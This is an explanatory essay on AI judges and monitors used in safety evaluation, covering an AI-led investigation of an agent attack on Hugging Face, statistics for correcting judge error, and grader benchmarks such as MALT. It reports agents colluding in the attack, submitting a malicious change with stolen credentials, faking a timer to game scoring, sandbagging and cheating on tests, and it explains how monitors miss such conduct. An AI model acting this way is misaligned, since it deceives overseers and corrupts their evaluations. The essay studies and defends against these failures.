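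The researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the transcripts to 10,000 novels. At six hours a novel, three people reading ten hours a day for six days would have finished about 30, or 0.3%.

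They therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, often with one agent managing many others. OpenAI supplied the computing credits, worth about $400,000. To look for a particular kind of behavior, the researchers used a process with several layers:

1. GPT-5.6 Sol read every section of every transcript and listed the entries that best showed the behavior. It explained each entry and rated its importance from 1 to 5.
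2. An analysis agent studied the highest-rated entries and a random selection of others. Sometimes it sent further agents to read whole transcripts.
3. The analysis agent wrote up its conclusions and chose the most noteworthy examples.
4. The researchers read as much of the write-up as they could, and checked what they could against the transcripts.

They ran twelve of these searches on the full set of transcripts. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. For three of the searches, the researchers lacked the time to read and use much of the final analysis. Wijk and colleagues conclude that they had to "defer to these agents to a substantial extent in practice". By the test set out earlier, many of the agents' judgments were de facto gates. Three experts were the last step in the process,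 but for most items they lacked the time or the information to disagree.

### What the analysts got wrong

Some of the mistakes were simple. An analysis agent preparing an early draft of a figure overlooked a large amount of data, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another agent made up differences between two sets of transcripts. A third, told to look for anything interesting, made many claims that did not hold up, though it also found some useful examples.

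False positives were fairly easy to correct. One search produced ten apparent cases of agents considering whether to alert a human, and the researchers looked at all ten and concluded that between three and six were real. Missed cases were harder to find, because nobody could read everything that a search had passed over. In another search, the classifier missed several cases, and the researchers learned this only when they came across those cases in other ways.

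The researchers could also test the agents' work when a question had a definite answer. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so an agent built a method for estimating them. When the researchers hid about 139,000 known times and used the method to estimate them, the typical error was about 12 seconds, although the test overrepresented parts of the transcripts with many known times. Another check showed that the researchers' search of an early, incomplete set of transcripts had missed some answers. They had identified who wrote only 3 of 15 messages about the attack, and OpenAI later searched the same set more thoroughly and identified who wrote 6.

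Judgments about motive could not be checked this way. Analysis agents examined 100 agents that had joined the attack in its busiest hour and classified 97 as wanting information about the software that scored the test. No separate record of the agents' motives exists, and the researchers did not have time to inspect the classifications in detail.

GPT-5.6 Sol tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The researchers asked a second analyst, using the same model, to review the case, and it made the account less accurate. It suggested that the first analyst may have made the behavior sound too serious, partly because the agent had "approval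 from the board", which was a message board where the agents were planning the attack. Albergotti compares this to excusing a bank robber because the other robbers had approved the job.

The researchers found no specific evidence that either analyst had deliberately misled them, but they could not rule it out. About 5% of the agents in the incident were running on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model was helping to investigate its own conduct. It had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was out of bounds, and reading about that cooperation might have made it more likely to cooperate again. Wijk and colleagues saw no lies in its analysis, but were not confident they would have detected any.

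### Whether people could have done without them

The researchers respond that a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI, which is hard to dispute given the amount of text. They also improved the results somewhat by changing their instructions to the agents. Still, they believe that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors and written much more useful reports. They are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

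Albergotti thinks the investigation was a real test of the idea, which some people hold, that humanity will be able to use AI to counter dangerous AI, and that the idea fell short. He quotes Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher from Redwood, who "semi-jokingly" called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. This is a fair warning about current methods, but the researchers had six days and models from a single company, the one whose agents they were investigating. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what a longer investigation with independent tools could achieve.

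People could also have done a smaller investigation by themselves. If they read 100 randomly chosen excerpts and found no example of some behavior, they could be 95% confident that it appeared in fewer than about 3% of excerpts. Such sampling is a good way to estimate how common something is, and it doesn't rely on a model to judge what is important. But it would probably miss an event that happened only once, and it couldn't trace how a plan passed among hundreds of agents. Even single excerpts were hard to interpret without a lot of context. The choice was therefore between a narrow account that people had verified and a much fuller one they had only partly verified.

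### Error, deception and accountability

Critics of AI judges often combine the objections that the judge may be wrong, that it may be deceptive, and that no one will be accountable for the result. Each objection needs different evidence and has a different remedy.

**Error** is the most familiar reason to keep a decision with people, and the one that better models are most likely to remove. People can measure it by grading a sample of the same items themselves. But people are not necessarily more accurate. In Anthropic's experiment, they stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. In the Hugging Face investigation, the researchers expected people to do better than the agents only if they had more time than was available. Whether error is a reason to keep a decision with people therefore depends on the task and how much attention they can give it.

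A judge with a low measured error rate could still be deceptive, giving accurate judgments when people were likely to check its work and misleading ones when they were not. Anthropic tested one form of bias by telling Claude who had written a transcript, and found that it favored its own work only slightly. Mowshowitz doesn't find this conclusive, because a model that could recognize Claude's writing would not need the label to favor it.

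Neither the Opus 4.6 evaluation nor the Hugging Face investigation found evidence of deliberate deception by a judge, but their methods might have missed it. A model capable of fooling an AI judge may also be able to fool a person reading the same transcript. Human graders, however, will not secretly cooperate with the model. An unrelated AI judge might offer some of the same protection if it does not share that model's errors or favor it.

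Accountability would be a concern even if a judge were accurate and honest. Someone has to explain a decision, answer for it if it goes wrong, and have the power to change it. Anthropic kept this arrangement at least formally for Opus 4.6, when its chief executive and a designated officer made the final safety determination. But people who approve a result produced by code they don't understand can give no reason for trusting it except that the model seemed to know what it was doing. Wildeford's proposal for outside evaluators with real authority addresses this problem, but it would achieve little if they had three days to read a thousand pages of machine analysis. Their approval would then delay the decision without adding much scrutiny.

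Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI but preserved some accountability by putting their names to the findings and identifying many of the results they could not verify. For example, they warned beside the table of the agents' motives that its classifications might contain errors, so readers can decide how much weight to give it.

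## The case for delegating only to judges whose error is known

Both positions described so far depend on how often the judge is wrong. A third position makes measuring that error a condition of delegating. Its supporters treat a model judge as a measuring instrument, which can be useful despite its errors if the user knows their size and direction. A team would first compare the judge with people on a sample of the task, then correct the judge's results for the errors found and send the cases it is likely to get wrong to a person.

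### How a grader goes wrong

An agreement score such as Cohen's kappa measures how far a grader departs from people, but not why. The grader may be erratic, or it may consistently mark harder than people do. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, describe UK AISI's method for telling these apart. It is a form of regression, which treats each score as the sum of several influences and estimates each influence with a range of uncertainty. In simplified form:

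underlying score = average + effect of the grader + effect of the model being graded + effect of this grader on this model

The last term captures favoritism, such as a grader giving higher marks to models from its own family. Researchers can add terms for the question and the length of the answer. The method also estimates where each grade begins on the underlying scale, because the step from 5 to 6 may be larger than the step from 9 to 10.

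In one worked example, people and model graders marked the same answers and agreed less often than chance would predict. The regression showed that most of the disagreement came from people consistently giving higher marks than the models. Removing that difference raised agreement substantially. An evaluator can adjust for this kind of constant shift, but not for erratic grading. All the data in the paper are simulated, so the example demonstrates the method but provides no evidence about real graders.

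RAND, a US research organization, has tested real AI judges. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents software that rewrites test items and checks whether the judge responds as it should. Some rewrites should change the verdict, such as turning an acceptable answer into one that breaks the rules or planting a violation in an agent's transcript. Others should not, such as adding blank lines, paraphrasing the text, or making the same content longer or shorter. The software also submits identical items repeatedly to see whether the verdict stays the same.

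None of the four judges tested, all older models by now, was reliable throughout. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests and responses, the judges gave the expected verdict on 72% of paraphrased items on average, but on only 50% to 62% of items whose layout had changed. On FORTRESS, which covers national security and public safety, they gave the expected verdict on only half of the answers rewritten to reverse the correct verdict.

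On agent transcripts, the judges made different kinds of mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of 16 planted violations, while the other three missed 2 each. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 4 of 16 transcripts that followed the rules, while the others wrongly flagged 1 each. Price was a poor guide to quality. Llama 4 Maverick had the best average on both HarmBench and FORTRESS, and cost about a twentieth as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5 per point of accuracy.

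These samples are too small to rank the judges. Five misses in 16 are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from 14% to 56%, and two misses in 16 with a rate from 3% to 36%. The tests also required people to correct 14 of the 16 transcripts into which a model had planted violations. The harness is therefore better for exposing a judge's weaknesses, such as sensitivity to blank lines, than for estimating its error rate on a particular evaluation.

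### What people checked at CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, used model judges to search for cheating in its own past evaluations. Hamin and Edelman of CAISI define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the task works in practice. Some agents asked to solve a hacking puzzle looked up the answer online. Others, asked to exploit a particular software flaw, instead crashed the server by flooding it with data.

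In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), several models read each transcript along with a list of known ways to cheat, examples of what to count and what to ignore, and information about the intended solution. Each model rated its confidence in its findings from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases where the average was at least 5.

The reviewers needed a lot of human help. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, staff began with deliberately overzealous reviewers, read what they flagged, and refined the instructions. Disagreements among the reviewers helped staff find unclear rules. The reviewers also struggled to tell whether an agent had solved its task, so staff gave them that information.

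People then checked every successful cheat that CAISI reported, but not every transcript the reviewers had cleared. Readers can therefore trust that the reported cases are real, but the published rates are lower bounds because the reviewers may have missed others. Those rates were 4.8% of runs on the software-flaw tasks, 0.3% on the hacking puzzles, and 0.1% and 0.2% for two kinds of cheating on a set of coding tasks.

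UK AISI went further with a similar monitor, testing it on cheating that people had found by hand. This gives an estimate of the monitor's miss rate, though UK AISI too presents its results as lower bounds. Cases found by hand may be easier to spot than the rest, so the monitor may miss more in practice than in the test. The two institutes and other evaluators have since published shared guidance, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes this guidance as a process of repeatedly designing and validating such tools.

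A person confirmed each case that CAISI's reviewers flagged, so those flags were only advisory. But CAISI suggests that where rule-breaking is common, evaluators could have a model judge automatically mark offending runs as failures. That would make the judge a gate, and its false alarms would turn real successes into failures, understating what the tested model can do.

### Correcting the flagged rate

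If an evaluator knows a judge's error rates, a short calculation can recover the true rate of bad items from the share the judge flagged. The flags include the bad items the judge caught and the harmless ones it flagged by mistake:

flagged rate = true rate × catch rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

The catch rate is the share of bad items that the judge flags, or one minus the miss rate. Rearranging gives:

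true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges and adds a confidence interval that reflects uncertainty about the error rates. In the paper's simulations, the usual interval around the raw score almost never contained the true value, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time, as intended.

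The judge in the earlier example flagged 575 of 10,000 transcripts, or 5.75%. With a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the true rate is 0.75 / 75, or 1%. If the false-alarm rate is actually 4%, the true rate is 1.75 / 76, or 2.3%. An error of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate more than doubles the estimate. The catch rate matters much less here, since lowering it from 80% to 70% raises the estimate only from 1% to about 1.2%.

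The correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the evaluated items as on the items people labeled. The two sets may contain different shares of bad items, so an evaluator can label a set with plenty of them. The judge must also flag bad items more often than harmless ones, a condition that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) spells out. As these two flag rates approach each other, the correction's denominator shrinks, and small errors in its inputs produce large errors in the result.

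*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction in a study of scientific peer review. GPT-5.4 decided whether pairs of items from different reviews were similar, and the researchers measured its errors on 164 labeled pairs. It recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the 94 others. The researchers then applied those rates to 65,704 pairs, assuming they stayed constant. Three errors in 94 is a false-alarm rate of about 3%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 9%. That uncertainty is a serious problem only if similar pairs are rare.

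### Many machine labels and a few human ones

**Prediction-powered inference** is another way to combine the two kinds of label. A judge labels a large set of items, people label a small random sample of them, and the evaluator uses the sample to measure how far the judge's average is off:

estimate = judge's average on the large set + average of (human label − judge's label) on the sample

Suppose the judge flags 5.75% of the large set. In a sample of 1,000 transcripts, it flags 60 and people find 12 bad ones, so its rate is 4.8 points too high. The corrected estimate is 5.75% − 4.8%, or 0.95%.

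This method does not need separate estimates of the catch rate and false-alarm rate, but it needs a sample that represents the items under evaluation. A set that people labeled last year, or one stocked with bad examples, is unsuitable. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on the method also assumes that evaluators choose items to label regardless of earlier results. Newer versions relax that condition.

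A refined version, called PPI++, gives the judge more weight the more closely its verdicts track the human labels. If the verdicts are nearly worthless, the weight falls toward zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. A bad judge then wastes computing time but does little harm to the result.

### Why rare harms need so many human labels

The table shows roughly how many human labels are needed with the example judge to estimate a true rate of 1% to within half a percentage point, at 95% confidence. The figures come from standard variance formulas, including the one Lee and colleagues use. They apply when the judge can label unlimited transcripts at no cost.

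| Method | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| Error-rate correction | 13,000 |
| Prediction-powered inference, basic version | 7,600 |
| People alone, reading a random sample | 1,500 |
| Prediction-powered inference, with weighting (PPI++) | 1,400 |

Two of the three methods that use the judge do far worse than ignoring it, and the best one saves only about 10% of the work. False alarms are about five times as common as the harm, so the evaluator has to measure their rate very precisely before subtracting them, and that takes thousands of labeled harmless transcripts.

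Lee and colleagues' formula implies that a judge equally accurate on bad and harmless items must be right more than 99% of the time for error-rate correction to beat people alone when 1% of items are bad. When half are bad, about 85% accuracy is enough. They also tested seven real judges on people's preferences between chatbot answers. None was accurate enough for correction to beat people alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark. Correction therefore works better for common outcomes, such as which of two answers people prefer, than for the rare failures that matter most in safety testing.

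The judge is more useful for deciding what people should read. If they sample flagged and passed transcripts separately, reading a much larger share of the flagged ones, the same calculation suggests that roughly 600 labels would be enough. This is only a rough guide, because the sample of passed transcripts would contain about one bad item on average, too few for the usual margin of error to be reliable. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) develops a similar approach that groups items by a model's stated confidence. That confidence does not have to be accurate, because the estimate is valid as long as people choose items at random within each group.

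Estimating the miss rate, which matters most for a gate, is even harder. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would contain about ten bad ones. If the judge caught eight of them, its catch rate could be anywhere from 49% to 94%. To collect 100 real examples, people would have to read about 10,000 transcripts. Evaluators often plant bad examples instead, as RAND did, and have to assume real ones are no harder to catch.

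### A judge that can decline to answer

A judge does not have to rule on every item. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, let it abstain when its confidence falls below a threshold, and choose the threshold so that its remaining verdicts agree with people at a guaranteed rate. The procedure has four steps:

1. The evaluator chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and an acceptable chance of missing it, such as 10%.
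2. People label a calibration set, usually of 500 items in these experiments.
3. Starting with a very high threshold, the evaluator calculates how large the disagreement rate could plausibly be among the items the judge would still decide.
4. The evaluator lowers the threshold until that figure would exceed the allowed 10%, and keeps the last threshold that passed.

The guarantee holds even if the confidence measure is poor, but the judge has to abstain more often. Models' own confidence estimates were poor, and GPT-4-turbo's were off by about 22 percentage points on average when it compared chatbot answers. Jung and colleagues reduced this error to about 10 points by showing the model examples of different annotators' choices, asking it to judge as each of them would, and measuring how much the answers agreed.

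They also arranged the judges in sequence, so that a cheap model passed uncertain items to a stronger one. On a set of text summaries with a 90% target, the system judged 55.7% of items and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random trials. GPT-4-turbo never met the target when it judged every item. The system left the other 44.3% of items undecided. If it did the same with the 4,100 red-teaming sessions for Fable 5.1, people would have to read about 1,800 of them, which would take about 300 hours at ten minutes each.

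In *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, Clegg, Hawkins and Habli (2025) propose a related rule for safety-critical work such as sorting hospital referral letters. Several evaluators assess the same case, and a person reviews critical judgments when the evaluators disagree. This catches uncertainty that a single judge does not report, but evaluators that share a blind spot will agree, so their error will not trigger a review.

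The guarantee in *Trust or Escalate* assumes that new items come from the same population as the calibration set. It covers only how often the judge agrees with humans, which makes it nearly useless for rare harms. If 1% of items are harmful, a judge that passes everything would satisfy a 95% guarantee without ever abstaining. An evaluator looking for rare harms would need a guarantee about the miss rate, which requires many labeled harmful examples.

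### When the measured error stops applying

Every method above uses errors measured on one set of items to interpret verdicts on another. Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that this can fail when the model under test changes. He compared two small models on biology questions with known answers, and Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower than Qwen before any correction. Correcting both scores with a single set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49.

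The correction made the result worse because the judge was much less able to tell right answers from wrong ones when Gemma had written them. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model put Gemma ahead by 14.9 points, but its interval still excluded the true difference. On math questions, the judge's errors on the two models looked similar enough to use one correction for both, yet that correction still produced a clear gap between models that were almost equally accurate. Fiedler recommends testing the judge separately on each model and making weaker claims when the results are poor.

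Calibration does sometimes carry over to other models. Jung and colleagues set their threshold using answers from one group of chatbots and tested it on answers from another, and the agreement guarantee still held in more than 90% of trials. But an evaluator can't know whether it will carry over to a new model without labeling some of that model's output. A company that releases a model every two months would need new labels for each release, when its experts have the least time.

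New attacks are a harder problem, because attackers look for items that the judge misses. A catch rate measured on last month's attacks may poorly predict the rate on next month's, and studies of graders under changed conditions have found large drops in accuracy. The model under test may also change its behavior. According to CyberScoop, UK AISI can currently detect cheating with a mix of manual review and model monitoring, but warns that future models may be better at hiding it.

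A policy change can make old labels wrong. CAISI used to tell agents in its software-flaw tests not to look up further details about the flaw, but later decided that they could download and inspect the program's source code. An agent that did so would have broken the old rule but not the new one. CAISI also found that clearer rules reduced its reviewers' false alarms, so the judge's error rate changed along with the definition of an error.

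### People as the standard

These methods also treat human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a rule for settling disagreements, but people disagree in many tasks. An average of 81.5% of annotators sided with the majority on the items that Jung and colleagues' judges declined to decide, compared with 90.2% on the items the judges decided. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 matched people's preferences in 68% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots. Some of the other 32% must be due to inconsistency among the people, but we can't tell how much from the percentage.

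Human labeling errors do the most damage when harmful transcripts are rare. If 1% of transcripts are harmful, and people catch all of them but also mislabel 1% of the harmless ones, they will label about 2% of transcripts harmful. A perfect judge scored against those labels would appear to miss half of the harmful transcripts. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) concludes that expert ratings remain the standard for judgments involving values, including safety assessment. Experts may make fewer mistakes, but they are the least likely to have time to label thousands of transcripts.

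### A correct rate and a correct decision

Even a perfect estimate of the error rate describes a group of items, not any one of them. In the running example, the correction shows that about 100 of the 10,000 transcripts are bad, but not which ones. That total may be enough to decide whether a 1% rate of bad behavior is acceptable in a new model, but deciding whether to let an agent delete a database requires knowing whether that particular command is safe.

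For a gate of the second kind, a known error rate still helps a team decide where to use the judge. A team that expects its classifier to miss 17% of overeager actions, as Anthropic's did in March, can estimate how many will get through in a month and how much harm they might do. It might accept those misses for edits that are easy to undo, but require a person's approval for changes to a live database.

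## How often AI graders of safety are wrong

A team that knows its AI grader's error rate can decide where to rely on the grader. But researchers who compare AI safety graders with people find very different error rates. In one test, a small grader missed fewer than 2% of unsafe answers, while in another, four graders did little better than guessing.

### How a grader works

Most graders are language models with written instructions. At RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared several designs, and the simplest, which puts everything into one prompt, usually did best. Grading takes four steps:

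1. The evaluator writes criteria that define a violation and explain what each score means.
2. Software combines the criteria with the item to be graded. The item may be one answer or the full transcript of an agent's work, which can be too long for a single prompt. METR (2025) cuts such transcripts into pieces and repeats the first five messages with each piece, so that the grader knows what the task was.
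3. The grader returns a score, often with a reason. METR asks for a number from 0 to 10.
4. The evaluator sets a threshold, and the software flags items that score above it.

Lowering the threshold catches more bad items but also flags more harmless ones. METR estimated that its staff could handle false alarms on about 5% of harmless transcripts during an evaluation, and it reported its graders' catch rates at that false-alarm rate. There can be few thresholds to choose from. Most of METR's graders, for example, rarely gave a score between 0 and 10.

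Researchers can also compare graders without choosing a threshold. They calculate **AUROC**, the chance that a grader scores a randomly chosen bad item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect grader and 0.5 for one that guesses.

### How models replaced human raters

Early safety benchmarks, such as *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) and *SOLID* (2021), relied on fixed collections of text and small classifiers that recognized toxic language. These tools became less useful once models could write long answers to open-ended requests, because dangerous instructions may contain no offensive words. Paying people to read every answer instead was expensive.

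In 2023, researchers showed that GPT-4's ratings of chatbot answers agreed closely with people's. The same year, Meta released Llama Guard, a model trained to classify unsafe text. HarmBench, released in 2024, included 400 harmful requests and a trained judge model, which let researchers compare attacks and defenses without hiring readers for each experiment.

People had a smaller part in this arrangement. They labeled a test set, and the developers confirmed that the judge agreed with the labels. Other researchers then used the judge on new models and attacks, where it may agree with human labels less often.

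### Near chance on apparent jailbreaks

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested whether it does. The researchers tried to get harmful answers to 100 HarmBench requests from four open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. They sent the requests directly and with four **jailbreak** methods, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. One method, Best-of-N, makes small random changes to a request and tries again, up to 10,000 times, then picks the answer that a judge scores as most likely to be harmful.

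A judge called StrongREJECT screened the answers, and people labeled only those it had flagged. They used a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted 3 or higher as harmful, whether or not the instructions the model gave would have worked. The researchers labeled 2,370 answers and hired labelers for the other 4,272. In a check of 90 of the hired labelers' assignments, the two groups agreed 95% of the time on whether an answer was harmful.

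The sample contained 6,642 answers that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. People rated 5,205 of them, about 78%, harmless. The researchers then gave four other judges 2,746 of the answers, half harmful and half harmless. The judges were right less than 60% of the time on average, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Accuracy also depended on which model had written the answer. When the researchers sent requests directly, HarmBench's own classifier was right on about 45% of answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of answers from the larger Gemma model. Another judge, JailJudge, had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.64 on the Llama model's answers, depending on the attack, so no threshold would have made it reliable. Averaging the judges' scores did not solve the problem either.

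These false alarms make attacks look more successful than they are. Researchers usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its attempts, and even a judge with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would flag about ten of 10,000 harmless answers. In one comparison of attacks, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

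However, the coin-flip figure describes a deliberately difficult sample, because the screening removed the plain refusals that any judge would recognize. Suppose a model refuses 900 of 1,000 requests, and a judge recognizes all 900 refusals but guesses on the other 100 answers. The judge will be right on about 95% of all the answers but only about 50% of the hard ones. The high agreement in earlier studies and the poor results in this one could therefore both be correct. Because of the screening, the audit also cannot show how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed. All four judges were specialized safety models, most from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not apply to the best general models.

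### Apologies and the order of answers

General models have weaknesses too. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 of them, all now old, by having them compare each answer with a copy that began with an apology. In one pair, both answers contained the same ten tweets promoting the chemtrail conspiracy theory, but the copy first stated that the chatbot could not respond. The two were equally unsafe, so the correct verdict was a tie.

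Most judges rated the copy with the apology safer. Its wins exceeded its losses by 97 percentage points when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge and by 83 points when GPT-4o was. Models often apologize when they refuse an unsafe request, so a judge can come to treat an apology as a sign of safety. However, Command R preferred the copy without the apology by 49 points, and the larger Command R Plus almost always called a tie.

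The effect was smaller when judges compared answers from two different models, as they would in practice. Adding apologies to one model's answers changed how often that model won by up to 15 points, while swapping the order of the two answers changed it by up to 29 points. Neither larger judges nor judges that agreed more with people were consistently harder to sway. Panels of judges were more robust, but the apologies still affected them.

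An evaluator who measures only agreement with people could therefore miss this weakness. If most of the safe answers in the test set contain an apology, a judge that looks for apologies will score well, but it will fail when a model apologizes and then complies with a harmful request.

### Which definition of safety the judge applies

Organizations disagree about what is unsafe. A newspaper may need descriptions of violence that a children's tutor should refuse to give, so evaluators usually include a written policy in the grader's prompt. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 graders followed such policies. Removing a conventional policy from the prompt changed accuracy by no more than about two percentage points, apparently because the graders had learned much the same rules in training.

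The researchers then altered the policy. One version classified every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another classified any mention of a sensitive subject as unsafe, including a question about where to find help for self-harm. On a set of prompts in four languages, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average, although the new policies required them to change more than 15%.

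The judges could follow unfamiliar rules in other cases. Most graded every item correctly under a policy that made only ball sports unsafe. When the researchers kept the altered policies but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2", the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. Explanations of recent slang and events also raised their average score by about 10% on prompts that were hard to judge without that information. They failed to follow a policy mainly when it contradicted what they had learned to call unsafe.

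In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) got a more encouraging result with judges of agents' actions. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost always in the expected direction. The two studies are compatible because a lenient policy changes how much risk is acceptable without reversing which subjects count as dangerous. Weng and colleagues also included many more ambiguous cases than their source benchmark contains, and a change in strictness should affect those cases.

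Weng and colleagues also reworded policies without changing their meaning, and had three people confirm that each pair was equivalent. The new wording changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the normal variation between runs. For three of the four small judges in the main test, the most disruptive edit was moving exceptions from the middle of the policy to a separate section at the front. Changes in meaning altered several times as many verdicts as rewording did, so the researchers overstate the problem when they describe the judges' reactions to the two as comparable in strength. GPT-5.6 Sol, a more advanced judge, showed no changes beyond normal variation after rewording. With a small judge, though, an evaluator who tidies up a policy between two model releases could mistake the effect of the edit for a change in the model.

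Verdicts vary a little even when the prompt stays the same. Tamba traced much of the flipping in the Japanese testing tool to its failure to set the grader's temperature, which controls randomness, so the provider applied its default of 1.0. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the flips but did not eliminate them, and Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer let users set it. With those models, an evaluator has to run the grader several times and report how often its verdict changes.

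### Closer agreement with people

Other tests have had much better results, including one based on HarmBench, the source of the requests in the coin-flip study. Dev and colleagues used 596 answers that three people had each marked as harmful or not, which gave every answer a score from 0 to 3. GPT-4.1's average error was 9.8% of the scale, or about 0.3 of a point. Prometheus, an older open model trained for grading, had an average error of 34.6%.

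The instructions affected the error rate as much as the choice of model did. When a model rewrote the grading criteria in more detail, GPT-4.1's error rate on the same answers rose to 43.6%. An evaluator who changes either the model or the prompt therefore has to measure the error rate again.

RAND also found that GPT-4.1 graded as well as nonexperts, at less than a thousandth of the cost. That comparison involved three people grading school essays and three grading answers about biology. None of them graded answers for safety, so it is still unknown whether GPT-4.1 would match nonexperts on HarmBench.

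*SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a safety judge while developing a defense for models that accept spoken requests. People labeled 500 answers without knowing which model produced them, whether the defense was on, or what the judge had decided.

| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: safe | 271 | 43 | 314 |
| People: unsafe | 3 | 183 | 186 |

The judge agreed with people on 90.8% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.81. It missed 1.6% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 13.7% of the safe ones. In all 43 false alarms, the model had refused and then said something harmless about the subject, such as why the request was dangerous or what legal alternatives existed. The judge seems to have flagged these answers for their topic and given too little weight to the refusal, which is the opposite of the mistake that apologies caused.

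Lin and colleagues conclude that their published attack success rates are, if anything, too high. This error is tolerable in a study of a defense. It would be a bigger problem in ordinary traffic, where unsafe answers are presumably much rarer than the 37% in this test. If only 1% of answers were unsafe and the judge's error rates stayed the same, about one flag in 15 would be right. The low miss rate is also uncertain, because three misses in 186 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 5%.

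### Reading agents' transcripts

A grader that reviews an agent has to follow a long series of actions and decide whether any of them broke the rules. METR built the MALT dataset to measure how well models do this. It contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them, including every transcript labeled as bad and 1,014 labeled as harmless.

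The dataset covers two main kinds of misbehavior, reward hacking and sandbagging. Reward hacking means getting a good score by cheating, for example by altering the scoring program. METR found 103 unprompted cases by looking into suspicious scores, searching for keywords and using models to suggest transcripts, and people checked each one. For sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, METR found no severe cases that had occurred naturally, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform without being caught. Another model then edited Claude's written reasoning to remove references to the instruction.

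The best graders caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging when the threshold was set to flag 5% of harmless transcripts. The best AUROC was 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging, both far above JailJudge's. Hiding the agent's reasoning from the graders made little difference for reward hacking, which usually leaves evidence in the code. But it made the graders noticeably worse at detecting sandbagging, because an agent that fails on purpose can look like one that simply failed.

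Some of the missed cases were obvious. One agent, asked to make a program run faster, changed the clock so that the scoring software would record a thousandth of the real time. In a code comment, the agent called this a "performance trick". The grader, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the transcript a suspicion score of 0 and said that the agent had not tampered with any timers. Someone who read only that explanation would have had no reason to open the transcript.

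*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated METR's test in October with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same false-alarm rate, the best of them caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. A year of progress had eliminated most of the missed reward hacking but hardly any of the missed sandbagging. The transcripts may not contain the evidence needed to detect the rest of the sandbagging. Part of MALT has been public since October 2025, so the newer models may have seen some of it in training.

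In the worked example near the start, the grader had a 5% false-alarm rate and a 20% miss rate, and six in seven of its flags were false when 1% of transcripts were bad. METR warns that the mix of transcripts in MALT does not indicate how common these behaviors are, so it can't be used to calculate how many flags would be right in practice. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehavior is, but not yet suitable where people need to catch nearly every case.

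Even the estimate for sandbagging is probably optimistic. METR says its staged examples are often obvious and expects that real sandbagging could be impossible to detect from individual transcripts. An agent might imitate a weaker model, for example. METR suggests comparing the agent's performance across many tasks, which a grader that reads one transcript at a time cannot do.

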